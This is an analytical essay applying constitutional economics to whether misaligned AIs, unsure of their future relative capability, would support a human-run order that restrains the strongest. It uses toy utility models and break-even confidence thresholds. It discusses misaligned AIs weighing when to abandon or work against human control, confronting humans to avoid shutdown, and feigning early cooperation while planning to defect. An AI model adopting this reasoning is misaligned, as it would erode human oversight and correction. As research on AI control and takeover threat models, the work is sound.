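# Would AIs unsure of their future relative capability want an external referee?

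## Choosing rules before knowing one's place

Constitutional economics studies how people choose the rules they will later have to live under. Its best-known argument is that people who cannot foresee where a lasting rule will leave them have a selfish reason to agree on rules that protect whoever ends up badly off. Similar reasoning might apply to advanced AI. If several AI systems come to pursue goals that nobody intended, and don't know which of them will become the strongest, they might want an outside party, in practice human institutions, to restrain whichever one does. They might also stop wanting this as soon as they learn which of them is strongest.

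Two such AIs, built by rival companies, are about equally capable today. One wants to run as many copies of itself as it can, and the other wants to raise its maker's share price by any means, including fraud. Each expects one of them to be well ahead within a year, but neither can tell which. Without outside constraints, the AI in front could take the other's chips and money or arrange its deletion. A human-run order of data-centre access controls, auditors, courts and police prevents this, but it also keeps the first AI from copying itself without limit and the second from committing fraud. Each AI has to decide whether to support that order or help bring it down before it knows whether the order will mostly protect it or restrict it.

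A *referee* here means a party outside the group of AIs that enforces rules among them; humans and their institutions fill the role. *Relative capability*, or *rank*, means how an AI's power to get its way compares with that of the other AIs. An AI can double its abilities in a year and still fall in rank if the others improve faster. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) use the word in much the same sense, and they argue that the mismatch of goals would put humans and AIs into strategic competition. The human referee therefore has its own stake in what the AIs do, and an AI has to weigh that stake against the protection the referee offers.

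### Why a lasting rule changes the calculation

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They separated constitutional choice, the choosing of rules, from the choices people later make within those rules. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* follows one self-interested person who must decide how many members of a group have to agree before it can act.

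As the number of members who must agree rises, the person expects less harm from decisions that others take against his interest, but more time and effort spent reaching agreement. The expected harm is greatest when any single member may act in the group's name, and it reaches zero under unanimity, because he can then veto whatever would hurt him. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for the whole of the gain. If k members must agree, the person picks the k that makes C(k) + D(k) smallest, where C is the expected harm from others' decisions and D is the expected time and effort of reaching agreement. Where the group could confiscate what he owns, C stays high until k is close to the full membership, so he will want something near a veto.

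This curve for C rests on the assumption that nobody can tell in advance which members will decide. Buchanan and Tullock contrast it with a rule that gives all power to one identified individual. Someone who can reasonably expect to be that individual foresees no harm from others, while everyone else foresees some. Buchanan and Tullock had people in mind, but an AI confident of becoming the most capable would be in the same position as the person who expects to hold all the power.

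Buchanan and Tullock argue that most choosers lack that confidence because a constitution governs a long series of later decisions. A person cannot tell whether he will be in the winning or the losing coalition on any one of them, so he assumes that he will sometimes be in each. It is therefore in his interest to choose rules that would serve someone whose preferences fell more or less at random. Players who settle the rules of a game before play begins are in a similar position. Buchanan and Tullock grant that rigging the rules is possible in principle, since people can often foresee an issue and see which rule would favour them on it. But a person who wants to rig the rules must also be sure that his gain on that issue outweighs his losses from the rule on all the others, which requires near-omniscience, and he must get the people it would hurt to agree.

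*The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) argues that people are unsure how a rule will affect them because it covers many cases and lasts a long time. In the book's example, a dairy farmer fights a cut in milk price supports because he knows what it will cost him. The same farmer might back a rule that ended political interference with all prices, because he can't tell whether he would gain or lose from it. The more general and permanent the rule, the harder it is for anyone to identify his own interest in it, and the more attention he pays to avoiding disaster.

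They illustrate that last step with a lottery. A community draws one member at random and lets that person decide who goes to prison and for how long. Every citizen has the same chance of being drawn, yet Brennan and Buchanan expect that citizens would almost certainly reject the scheme, because the possible losses far outweigh the expected gains. How far depends on the citizens' risk aversion, which is their preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. The example comes close to the case of the two AIs above if a year of AI development replaces the lottery and deletion replaces prison, though Brennan and Buchanan did not make this substitution themselves.

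This reasoning does not require good character. Brennan and Buchanan offer rules as an alternative to moral improvement, a way for people to live together "moral warts and all". The reasoning also depends little on what the chooser wants. Economists usually assume that people seek wealth, but Brennan and Buchanan point out that the effects of general and lasting rules are harder to predict whatever a person is trying to maximise. The argument is therefore worth trying on misaligned AIs. An AI that wants copies of itself and an AI that wants a higher share price can both be unsure whether a rule will help them.

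### Three kinds of veil

Theories differ in how they treat uncertainty about one's place. The economist John Harsanyi, in papers from the 1950s, imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone in society. If there are n positions, and u₁, u₂, …, uₙ stand for how well each one fares under a rule, Harsanyi's chooser picks the rule with the highest average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n. Since only the total counts, a heavy loss in one position can be worth accepting for large enough gains elsewhere. AIs choosing this way would favour a referee only if it raised the average across them.

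In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing rules for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they do not know their own position or the odds of holding any particular one. They choose the rule under which the worst-off person does best. By that standard, a referee is the better choice whenever the weakest AI does better with one, however much the strongest has to give up.

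Buchanan's chooser knows who he is, what he owns and what he wants, but not how a lasting rule will affect him. Brennan and Buchanan call this a *veil of uncertainty*. A simple way to write his problem, though not one they use, is to have him maximize p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ, where each p is the probability he actually assigns to ending up in a position and each u is his utility there. With equal probabilities, he chooses as Harsanyi's chooser does. If he becomes certain of the first position, only u₁ is left in the sum, and outcomes in the other positions no longer affect his choice.

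The three theories also describe their choosers differently, and only Buchanan's description could be literally true of an AI system. Liberty Matters' 2013 essay *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher* describes Rawls's contract as hypothetical, with time, place and even personality stripped away, whereas Buchanan's parties start from their actual positions and look for a change that leaves them better off. Brennan and Buchanan themselves record the objection that real people may be unable to choose as if they did not know who they were. The objection is stronger for a misaligned AI. An AI indifferent to fairness has no reason to ask what it would have wanted had it been its rival, and neither Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone nor Rawls's ignorance is true of it. But an AI that really does not know whether it will be outclassed next year needs no thought experiment or moral motive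 to care about how the outclassed fare.

Buchanan's veil can be thin because it depends on uncertainty people actually have, whereas Rawls can stipulate complete ignorance. Brennan and Buchanan think that making rules more general and permanent can thicken the veil, with Rawls's version as the limiting case. The *Liberty Matters* essay is less hopeful, because people often know quite precisely how a new rule would affect them. Its example is public pensions and debts, where a person's generation determines whether he wins or loses. AI systems also come in generations, and a model that knows its developer is already training a successor knows something about its future rank, even if it cannot tell how it will compare with other companies' models. The textbook chapter *The constitution as a utilitarian contract* describes Buchanan and Tullock's theory as both positive and normative, an account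 of how people choose as well as how they should. Whether real constitutions come about in this way is disputed.

### What the argument needs

The argument depends on four conditions when applied to AIs. The list is based on the economists' reasoning, but they did not write it for machines.

1. The AIs are really uncertain about their future rank.
2. An AI that turns out weak has something to lose.
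3. The referee can enforce its rules, on the strongest AI as well as the rest.
4. The AIs choose before they know their ranks.

Uncertainty about rank is narrower than uncertainty about the future. An AI might have no idea how capable any system will be in five years and still be sure that it will lead, if it controls the most computing power and expects to keep it. It would be unsure of its rank only if it thought the order could change. Buchanan and Tullock make the same point about social classes. Their analysis hardly applies to a society split into fixed groups, one of which is clearly dominant, but it can hold among very unequal groups as long as people move between them.

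The second condition fails if strong AIs would leave weak ones alone anyway, or if an AI's goals do not depend on its keeping any power. It can also fail if the referee forbids the AI's goal. The share-price AI can pursue most of its goal within the law, but an AI whose goal humans would never permit in any form gains little from protection against its rivals, because the rules that protect its resources also prevent it from using them for that goal. The relevant loss is how much worse an AI would do as a weak party among unrestrained AIs than under human rules, and for some goals that difference may be small.

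The constitutional literature discusses the choice of rules more than their enforcement. Brennan and Buchanan note that even ordinary market cooperation needs a proper structure of rules and a way to enforce them, but they then write mostly about the rules. Among AIs, enforcement is the first problem, because the party that most needs restraining is by definition the one best able to resist. The argument for an external referee simply assumes that humans could restrain the strongest AI. The referee must also be impartial enough to serve as insurance, since an AI that expects the referee to side with its rival gets no protection.

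Buchanan and Tullock argue that members of a dominant group who know they are dominant would never, on purely economic grounds, adopt rules that give weaker people an equal part in government. They also assume that everyone must consent at the constitutional stage, so a constitution rigged against some people would need those people's agreement. AIs facing a human-run order would be dealing with one that already exists, and they could choose again every day whether to comply with it, defend it or work against it. An AI with enough power could later turn against the order and succeed without anyone's consent.

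### How far the idea has reached writing on AI

Writers on AI have used constitutional economics mainly to advise human designers. In July 2026 the engineer Ali Ghoroghi applied it to the software agents that now run heating, energy use and traffic, in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026). He takes from Buchanan and Tullock the idea that parties who disagree about outcomes can agree on higher-order rules while unsure of their future positions. His constitution is a set of machine-readable rules that bind every agent, regardless of who built it. These rules govern how lower rules change and are harder to amend. A "digital twin", a running model of the physical building, checks each command before it reaches the equipment, and commands that break the rules do not run.

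That digital twin is a referee in a fairly strict sense, since it is independent of every agent it checks. Ghoroghi also admits that it can be wrong, through sensor drift or faulty calibration, and asks who will audit it. But the people whose agreement matters in his scheme are the owners, occupants and operators for whom the agents act. He asks which rules a society of humans could accept but not whether the agents would accept them, a question that hardly matters where the machinery can block every forbidden command.

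Other work shares this starting point. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for institutions that keep populations of agents accountable and directed toward human purposes. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares two ways of finding rules for AI agents in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. In one, the agents deliberate. In the other, an evolutionary search tries candidate rules and keeps those that score well on group stability. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), language models draft constitutional provisions, many of which resemble the right to life or the ban on slavery. The models do not choose under uncertainty about which of them will be strongest, so their drafts do not show whether such uncertainty would change what they wrote.

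A few authors have asked what would keep powerful AIs law-abiding among themselves. Robin Hanson's 2009 post *Prefer law to values* argues that people will be safer if robots keep the peace with one another under the same law that they use with people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why robots might want such a law too. A majority that plunders one minority makes the next plunder easier to organise, so many of its members should expect a fair chance of being the next victims. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that AIs which own property would hesitate to seize what humans own, because each would then wonder whether it was the next target. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he imagines humans ranked below weak, middling and strong AIs. The weak AIs would expect to be treated as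 the humans are, since further progress may make them useless too.

Assadi's AIs come closest to the two at the start, because they care about the weak for fear of becoming weak themselves. But in his account, a shared habit of respecting property protects the weak, and the AIs keep it up because all of them benefit. No outside party has to overpower the strongest. In the LessWrong post, too, the agents do the enforcing themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AIs could run such a system and leave humans out of it.

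Two other pieces focus more directly on uncertainty about rank. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay published on April Fools' Day, suggests that superintelligences merging their goals might give the weaker ones extra weight, so that each does better if it turns out to be weak. It compares this reasoning to Rawls's veil of ignorance, but the merger it describes has no referee. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals to share power are possible only while neither side knows who would otherwise dominate, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. It mainly considers the United States and China, and treats their lack of a stronger power to appeal to as a central obstacle.

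A limited search found no work that directly states that misaligned AIs, unsure of their future rank, would support human-enforced order because it restrains whichever of them becomes strongest.

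## The case for wanting a referee while future rank is unknown

Anyone who supports a rule against theft gives up his own chance to steal. *The Calculus of Consent* discusses this trade-off in its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. A person would like to stay free to harm others, but he expects to be harmed more often, so he looks for an arrangement that protects him even though it restricts him too. An AI with dangerous rivals could have a stronger reason to do the same, because its losses might be final. A person who loses a vote usually keeps his house and votes again next year, while an AI that turns out weakest among unrestrained rivals could be deleted. So it might accept a human-run order, giving up part of what it would gain by winning and taking everything, to avoid being deleted if it loses.

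### Two AIs and 100 units

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers and does not come from the literature. Two AIs contest 100 units of resources, such as chips, energy and money. Each has an even chance of being the stronger. Without a referee, they fight, which destroys 10 units. The stronger AI takes the remaining 90 and the weaker gets nothing. With a referee, they do not fight. Humans keep 20 units, and each AI gets 40 regardless of rank.

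Suppose an AI values every unit equally. It expects ½ × 90 + ½ × 0 = 45 units without a referee and gets 40 with one, so it refuses the referee.

Now suppose the AI values the square root of its units, so it needs four times as many to be twice as well off. The fight is then worth ½ × √90 + ½ × √0 = 4.74 to it, and the referee is worth √40 = 6.32, so it accepts the referee. An even chance of 90 units is worth the same to this AI as 22.5 units for certain, so humans could keep up to 55 of the 100 units before it preferred to fight.

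An AI much less risk-averse than the square-root AI would also accept the referee. If an AI values x units at xᵃ, then a = 1 gives the linear AI and a = ½ gives the square-root AI. With the numbers above, the AI accepts the referee whenever a is below about 0.85.

Suppose the fight destroys d of the 100 units and using the referee reduces the AIs' total by r units. A linear AI with an even chance of winning expects (100 − d)/2 units from fighting and (100 − r)/2 units with the referee, so it wants the referee only if d is larger than r. Here d is 10 and r is 20, so the linear AI refuses.

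Uncertainty about rank contributes less to this result than the constitutional argument might suggest. If the AIs knew their ranks, the stronger would lose 50 units by accepting the referee and the weaker would gain 40. A linear AI that could be either one expects to lose 5 on average, so under uncertainty both AIs reject the referee, even though the weaker would accept it if it knew its rank. If the fight destroyed 30 units instead, the stronger AI would lose only 30 by accepting, the average would be a gain of 5, and both AIs would accept before learning their ranks. Uncertainty therefore leads linear AIs to favour whichever arrangement leaves more units for the two of them together. This is Harsanyi's standard, reached here through self-interest, and the referee meets it only when fighting wastes more units than the referee does.

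### Worst cases and more rivals

An AI could also ignore the odds and, like Rawls's choosers, pick the arrangement whose worst outcome is better. This rule is called *maximin*. The worst outcome is 0 units without a referee and 40 with one, so an AI following maximin would accept the referee. It would still accept if humans kept 98 units and left each AI with 1. But unlike Rawls's choosers, an AI may be able to estimate its chances, and maximin would be a strange rule for it unless it considered every estimate worthless.

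Adding rivals makes the gamble riskier for each AI. Suppose n equally placed AIs contest the 100 units. Without a referee, the winner still takes 90, while a referee would still keep 20 for humans and divide the other 80 equally among the AIs.

| Number of AIs | Linear AI, without and with a referee | Square-root AI, without and with a referee | Most that humans could keep before the square-root AI refuses |
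|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 and 40 | 4.74 and 6.32 | 55 |
| 5 | 18 and 16 | 1.90 and 4.00 | 82 |
| 10 | 9 and 8 | 0.95 and 2.83 | 91 |

The linear AI refuses the referee however many rivals there are. Its chance of winning falls as rivals join, but its share under the referee falls at the same rate. Buchanan and Tullock reason that people want protection because they will be harmed more often than they harm others. That reasoning does not work for this AI, since one rare win can make up for many losses. The square-root AI, however, values a one-in-ten chance of 90 units among ten rivals the same as 0.9 units for certain, so it prefers the referee's offer of 8.

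More rivals could still change the linear AI's answer by making conflict more destructive. If a fight among five AIs destroyed 30 units, each would expect 14 units without a referee and 16 with one.

### How bad losing is, and how safe the referee is

In the model, the loser gets nothing, but a winner might have reasons to leave it something. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) analyses a misaligned superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and robbing them. Even if humans can neither punish it nor escape, a patient AI takes only part of what they make, because ruining them would leave less to take later. A dominant AI might treat a weaker AI the same way, though Thompson does not apply this analysis to that case.

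If the winner in the two-AI model left the loser 10 of the 90 units, the square-root AI would still prefer the referee, by 6.32 to 6.05. It would be indifferent if the loser kept about 17 units, and would prefer to go without the referee if the loser kept more. So the insurance argument works only if losing is very bad. For an AI it may well be, because a winner that can copy itself could run its own copies on the loser's chips instead of keeping a less capable worker.

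The 40 units under the referee are not certain either. The AI might support the referee and still end up with nothing, for example because humans shut it down. The square-root AI accepts only if the chance of ending up with nothing is below a quarter, since 0.75 × 6.32 = 4.74. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single AI that decides whether to confront humans. In its analysis, the risk of shutdown can make it worthwhile for a misaligned AI to eliminate human control. Humans who expect this have a reason to shut the AI down first. A misaligned AI would have to weigh the danger of shutdown against the danger from its rivals.

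The referee might also fail to act. In the version of Thompson's model where humans can punish theft, they do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself. The humans in that model are the victims, but they might lose very little when one AI robs another. A weak AI could then count on them only if they had their own reason to step in, such as a fear that the winner would turn on them next. If the referee does nothing, an AI that kept its means of fighting is back in the original contest. It is worse off than before only if it gave up those means in return for protection.

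### The AI that would rather gamble

So far, the case for a referee applies mainly to AIs that value each extra unit of resources less than the last, and a misaligned AI might not be like that. The commenter aphyer raised this problem under Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, in which superintelligences strike a bargain without knowing which of them is strongest. Aphyer wrote that an AI that values every paperclip equally would take a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips over a guaranteed half. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give a similar example in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). If a risk-neutral AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

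One of the two AIs in the opening example wants to run as many copies of itself as it can, which seems to be this kind of goal. If the billionth copy matters as much to it as the first, and each copy needs the same hardware, it values hardware linearly.

One reply is that conflict may be very destructive. A linear AI in the two-AI model accepts the referee if a fight would destroy more than 20 units. Luke Perrin, another commenter on *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, argued that the amount destroyed depends on the technology of war. The weaker side might be able to destroy 99% of what the stronger side owns if attack is much easier than defence, but perhaps only its own holdings if defence is easier.

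Perrin argued, however, that when attack is easy, two AIs that could ruin each other might agree to split everything evenly. In the model, that deal would give each AI 50 units and humans none, which is better for both AIs than either the fight or the referee. Costly conflict therefore strengthens the case for a human referee only if the AIs can't make such a deal or can't trust each other to keep it. Assadi notes that, according to bargaining theory, even fully rational parties may be unable to reveal their real strength without weakening their position, and may be unable to bind their future selves.

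Another reply is that many goals need only modest resources. If an AI needs 30 units to achieve its whole goal and has no use for more, a referee raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%. But if the goal takes 60 units, getting 40 is useless to the AI, so it would choose the fight.

The Forethought essay proposes training AIs to have extremely modest wants by approximately following the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If an AI with α = 0.01 sees a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance that humans will pay it as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough to keep it from rebelling. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the offer must be about $3.94 million, which is still tiny compared with the value of the universe.

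These AIs get nearly all their possible utility from a small amount of wealth, so they choose mostly by how likely each option is to secure that amount. Thornley and MacAskill apply this reasoning to payments from humans, but it also applies to protection from rivals. Such an AI would support a referee if it thought its chance of keeping a modest share under the referee was higher than its chance of winning a fight with its rivals.

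Nobody knows whether training could produce such preferences in very capable systems. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter doubted that anything like current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. A co-author of the essay was also unsure, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying, and somewhat better for less advanced AIs. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training for risk aversion with twelve written constitutions also increased preferences for myopic reward. That could weaken the insurance argument, because an AI that cares little about next year has little reason to insure against being weakest then.

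Even an AI with diminishing returns can prefer to gamble if it can spread the risk. Suppose it faced many small, independent contests instead of one large one and could pool its winnings. It would almost certainly end up with close to 45 units, and since √45 is 6.71, the square-root AI would turn down the referee's 6.32. The Forethought essay discusses the same difficulty for AIs that run as many copies, and finds that agents with its recommended utility function avoid it. Other AIs, however, may be unable to spread their risk this way when they compete for rank, because copies of one model share its strengths and weaknesses, so a rival that overtakes one of them has probably overtaken them all.

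Another reply is that an AI may be uncertain about its own goals. According to Forethought's essay, AI preferences may be messy, dependent on context and hard to capture in a simple formula. The essay does not argue that an AI unsure of its preferences should be cautious, but the two-AI model can illustrate this argument. Suppose an AI does not know whether it values units linearly or by their square root, and it scales both so that having all 100 units counts as 1. Accepting the referee leaves it 0.05 worse off if its values are linear and 0.158 better off if they follow the square root. It therefore accepts if it thinks the square-root possibility is more than about 24% likely.

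That figure is fragile because it depends on how the AI puts two kinds of value on a common scale. The AI would also have to consider goals that humans forbid. If its real goal might be one of those, the 40 units could be worthless to it, and uncertainty about its goals would become a reason to fight.

### Fear of being robbed next

Assadi expects the fear of being the next victim to keep AIs from robbing humans, and that fear could also make them want rules against theft. He compares humans among AIs to Alaska among the American states. Alaska holds roughly $1 trillion in non-federal wealth, which the other 49 states could take by amending the constitution. He thinks they refrain mainly because total confiscation would destroy trust in property, and people who fear losing what they own stop working and investing. He argues that the same fear could restrain even a paperclip maximiser, provided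 there are many AIs and none can win a revolution alone. Such an AI could work, invest and buy paperclips instead of stealing.

His historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. In the AXRP interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia had also just fought a world war and was in a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of confiscation alone. But a much smaller loss would matter in the two-AI model, where even linear AIs would want the referee if fighting and the insecurity it causes together destroyed more than 20 of the 100 units.

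A legal order could also increase the total to be shared. Salib and Goldstein argue that certain legal rights for AIs would let humans and AIs make many small trades that benefit both. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) also argues that humans would gain from a legal framework that gives AIs an incentive to avoid theft and violent rebellion. Any gains from trade under the referee would offset the 20 units that humans keep.

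Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, doubted that robbing humans would frighten other AIs. He thought the AIs could draw a clear line between those that still do useful work and those that do not, so the useful ones would feel safe. Assadi replied that the useful AIs would probably become obsolete too, while still owning what they had earned. This reply depends on AI progress continuing and older AIs being unable to keep up. Assadi suggested that if older AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely, perhaps humans could too. Filan thought that AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can record how an AI was trained and inspect its inner workings.

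Historical examples differ on whether expropriating a weaker group benefits the stronger one. Assadi writes that after Andrew Jackson's administration took land from the Cherokees and other tribes that had treaties with the United States, the remaining tribes found it much harder to take American offers seriously, and the wars with them became costlier. But he also thinks the British colonisation of Tasmania is a plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the colonists, who were vastly more powerful than the Tasmanians and shared no legal system with them.

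An AI that expects to stay far ahead of all the others would fear being next the least. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly surpasses everyone else. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, at 5–10%. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that many older arguments about AI risk assumed an AI in something like that position, which could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If one AI did pull that far ahead, the others would have more reason to want a referee, because a shared respect for property would no longer protect them from the strongest. A human referee would help them only if it could restrain that AI.

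## The case that support ends once ranks are known

An AI that does not know its future rank can treat a referee as insurance against being the weaker. In the two-AI model, it gives up 50 units under the referee if it turns out to be the stronger. Once it learns that it is the stronger, it has no loss left to insure against, and if it is purely self-interested it has no reason to keep supporting the referee. Similarly, a farmer who insures against drought would not do so if he already knew the rains would come. This argument applies to a single choice. AIs that expect to deal with each other again, or that can bind themselves in advance, may have other reasons to comply.

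The last chapter of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), *Beyond Pragmatism*, treats adopting a rule and obeying it afterwards as different choices with different downsides. When a group adopts stable rules, the benefits may outweigh the downsides for everyone. Later, each member does best by being the only one to break them, so the group has to put resources into enforcement. An AI could support the referee one month and work against it the next if its estimate of its own chances changed, even if its other views stayed the same.

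### Break-even confidence

An AI does better without the referee if its probability of ending up strongest is above a threshold, called its *break-even confidence*. Suppose an AI in the two-AI model thinks it will be the stronger one with probability p, and let u(x) be the value it places on x units. A fight is then worth p × u(90) + (1 − p) × u(0) to it, and the referee is worth u(40). Both kinds of AI in the model place zero value on having nothing, so the two options are equally good when p = u(40) / u(90).

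For the square-root AI, that is √40 / √90, or exactly two thirds. For the linear AI, it is 40/90, or 44%, which is below an even chance, so it refused the referee from the start.

Other assumptions move these figures, though not very far.

| Version of the two-AI model | Linear AI leaves above | Square-root AI leaves above |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 44% | 67% |
| Humans keep nothing, so each AI gets 50 | 56% | 75% |
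| The fight destroys 30 units instead of 10 | 57% | 76% |
| The loser keeps 10 of the 90 units | 43% | 55% |
| The referee leaves an AI with nothing one time in ten | 40% | 60% |

A referee that took a smaller share would keep the AIs' support only a little longer. Even if humans took nothing for themselves, an AI with square-root utility would want to leave once it was more than three-quarters sure of winning.

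How the AI values resources matters more. Suppose it values w units at 1 − e^(−0.1w), a version of the modest preferences that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. Then 40 units give it almost everything it wants, and its break-even confidence is about 98%.

Adding rivals instead lowers the break-even confidence. With ten equally placed AIs, each gets 8 units under the referee, and the square-root AI's break-even confidence falls to √8 / √90, or about 30%. Once its chance of winning exceeds that level, it would abandon the referee even if it still expected to lose, because it values that chance of 90 units more than the 8 units it would get under the referee.

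### How little evidence it takes

Odds make it easy to calculate how quickly an AI learns its rank. An AI with an even chance of being the stronger one starts at odds of 1 to 1, and two-thirds confidence means odds of 2 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the AI is the stronger one than if it is the weaker one.

Suppose the AIs take a test that the stronger one wins two times in three. A single win then moves the winner's odds of being the stronger from even to 2 to 1. At exactly those odds, the square-root AI is indifferent to having a referee, and any further evidence that it is the stronger would lead it to oppose one.

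Reaching break-even takes longer when the evidence is weaker. If the stronger AI wins only about 55% of tests, it is 1.2 times as likely to win each one as the weaker AI. Successive wins by one AI raise the odds that it is the stronger to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07, so the fourth win reaches break-even. The four tests must be independent, since an AI learns little more from four benchmarks that measure nearly the same skill than from one. Real results would also be mixed, and each loss would cancel a win. On average, it would take about 15 of these weak tests for one of the two AIs to get four wins ahead.

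So an AI can stop supporting a referee long before anyone knows the ranks for certain. At break-even, the square-root AI still puts its chance of losing everything at one in three. The AI with modest wants is much slower to withdraw its support, but six consecutive pieces of two-to-one evidence would be enough to raise its confidence past 98%.

All this evidence matters here only if it helps predict who will be stronger when a fight comes. A win today is weaker evidence of that if the AIs expect their ranks to change before then.

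### Who leaves and who stays

As one AI grows more confident that it is the stronger, the other has more reason to want protection. An AI with a 20% chance of being the stronger values the fight at 0.2 × √90 = 1.90 and the referee at 6.32. The referee's advantage is therefore 4.43, up from 1.58 at even odds. A 20% chance of 90 units is worth the same to this AI as 3.6 units for certain, so humans could keep almost 93 of the 100 units, split the rest equally between the two AIs, and still have its support.

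Its rival, which has an 80% chance of winning, values the fight at 7.59 and prefers it to the referee. This ends the unanimous agreement that the constitutional argument was supposed to establish. A vote between the two AIs would be a tie, but the stronger AI doesn't have to settle the matter by voting, and it is more likely to win if it leaves. The weaker AI could still help humans enforce the rules, for instance by reporting on its rival, though it might instead try to join the stronger side.

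### News that comes too early

Information that arrives before people can insure can leave them unable to share their risk, which economists call the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined people who hold claims to corn, some of which pay out only in one kind of weather and some only in another. Normally they would trade these claims to spread their risk. But if someone announces next year's weather before trading opens, holders of the right claims become richer and the others have nothing of value to trade. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people, not knowing which group they would be in, would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

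The square-root AIs would do the same. If they learn their ranks before the referee is in place, the stronger refuses the referee and they fight. Before learning its rank, each AI then faces an even chance of 90 units or nothing, which it values the same as a certain 22.5, while the referee would have given it a certain 40. Each would give up as much as 17.5 units to delay a decisive test of strength until the referee was secure.

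Hirshleifer allowed that early news can also be useful, because people can produce more once they know what the weather will be. Early news might similarly help the AIs avoid a fight. If the weaker AI knew it would lose and gave in at once, the winner would take 100 units instead of 90. But for an AI whose utility is the square root of its units, an even chance of 100 units is worth only 5.00, well below the 6.32 it would get with a referee.

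In Hirshleifer's account, people who have already traded to their preferred positions have no such reason to fear the news. A farmer who has sold his claim on a wet year delivers the corn if it rains. This seems to favour setting up the referee early, but it depends on people honouring their trades, which Hirshleifer's model of perfect markets assumes. The two AIs have only the referee to hold the winner to the deal, and the winner now wants to be rid of it.

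Support could end even before ranks are known if the AIs disagree about which is stronger. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces only $5 worth of useful knowledge about which horse is fastest. Several owners, each convinced that his own horse will win, might still pay for the race together. Two AIs could make the same mistake. If each is 70% sure of being the stronger, each values the fight at 6.64 and prefers it to the referee, so both would agree to do without human order even though at least one of them is overconfident.

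### Promises the winner would have to keep

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) considers a related difficulty with agreements made behind a veil. He assumes that the people choosing principles have a sense of justice, that they all know this about one another, and that they will not agree to anything they could keep only with great difficulty. Their agreement is permanent, so each must be able to honour it "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". Rawls calls the difficulty of honouring it the *strains of commitment*.

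He uses the idea mainly on behalf of the people who end up worst off. Someone who agreed to maximise average welfare might later have to give up his freedom for the greater benefit of others, and might be unable to do it. *The Strains of Commitment*, a paper on these passages, notes that on some readings they are central to Rawls's case against utilitarianism.

With a referee, the winner bears the strain, because it has to give up its 50 units. Rawls writes that those who benefit from clearly unjust institutions may find it hard to accept change, but will know that they could not have kept their position anyway. A dominant AI, however, might know that it could keep its position. Humans also can't count on it to have the sense of justice that Rawls gives his choosers. He points out that people in ordinary life, unlike those choosers, know their situation and can exploit it.

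By Rawls's test, an AI cannot agree to the referee in good faith if it expects to defect once it is two-thirds confident of winning a fight. Helping to set up the referee may still be rational, though. Suppose the referee can start only if both AIs contribute 5 units each. If the referee lasts, each AI ends up with 35 units. If it collapses, they fight, and the winner takes 80. An AI whose utility is the square root of its units would contribute if it thought the referee had at least about a 19% chance of lasting.

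Humans could therefore learn very little from early cooperation, because an AI that means to keep the agreement and one that plans to break it if it wins would both contribute their 5 units.

### New terms when strength shifts

Buchanan thought that when relative power changed, people would often renegotiate their agreement before it collapsed. He starts from what he calls the natural distribution. The chapter *Constitutional Contract* explains it with two people on an island without laws. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing the mix. What each then holds depends on his strength as well as his productivity. Both would gain by putting less effort into guarding and stealing, so they have a reason to agree to disarm, but the bargain starts from what each could hold without an agreement.

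The next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, gives a numerical example. Without law, person A would have 10 units and person B would have 2. They disarm, and the savings bring them to 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that without law they would now have 6 each. He worries that B will break the old agreement, and may accept a change to 13 and 9 to keep the peace. Buchanan argues that having signed the original contract gives B no economic reason to obey it. B might feel bound by his word, but he has the same material temptation to break the contract as someone who inherited it.

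B's threat in this example is weak because he would lose by carrying it out. He gets 7 units under the old agreement and would get 6 if lawlessness returned. The stronger AI, however, would gain 50 units by carrying out its threat. Peace in Buchanan's example also adds 10 units to what the two people would otherwise have, but in the two-AI model, the AIs have less to divide under the referee than without it.

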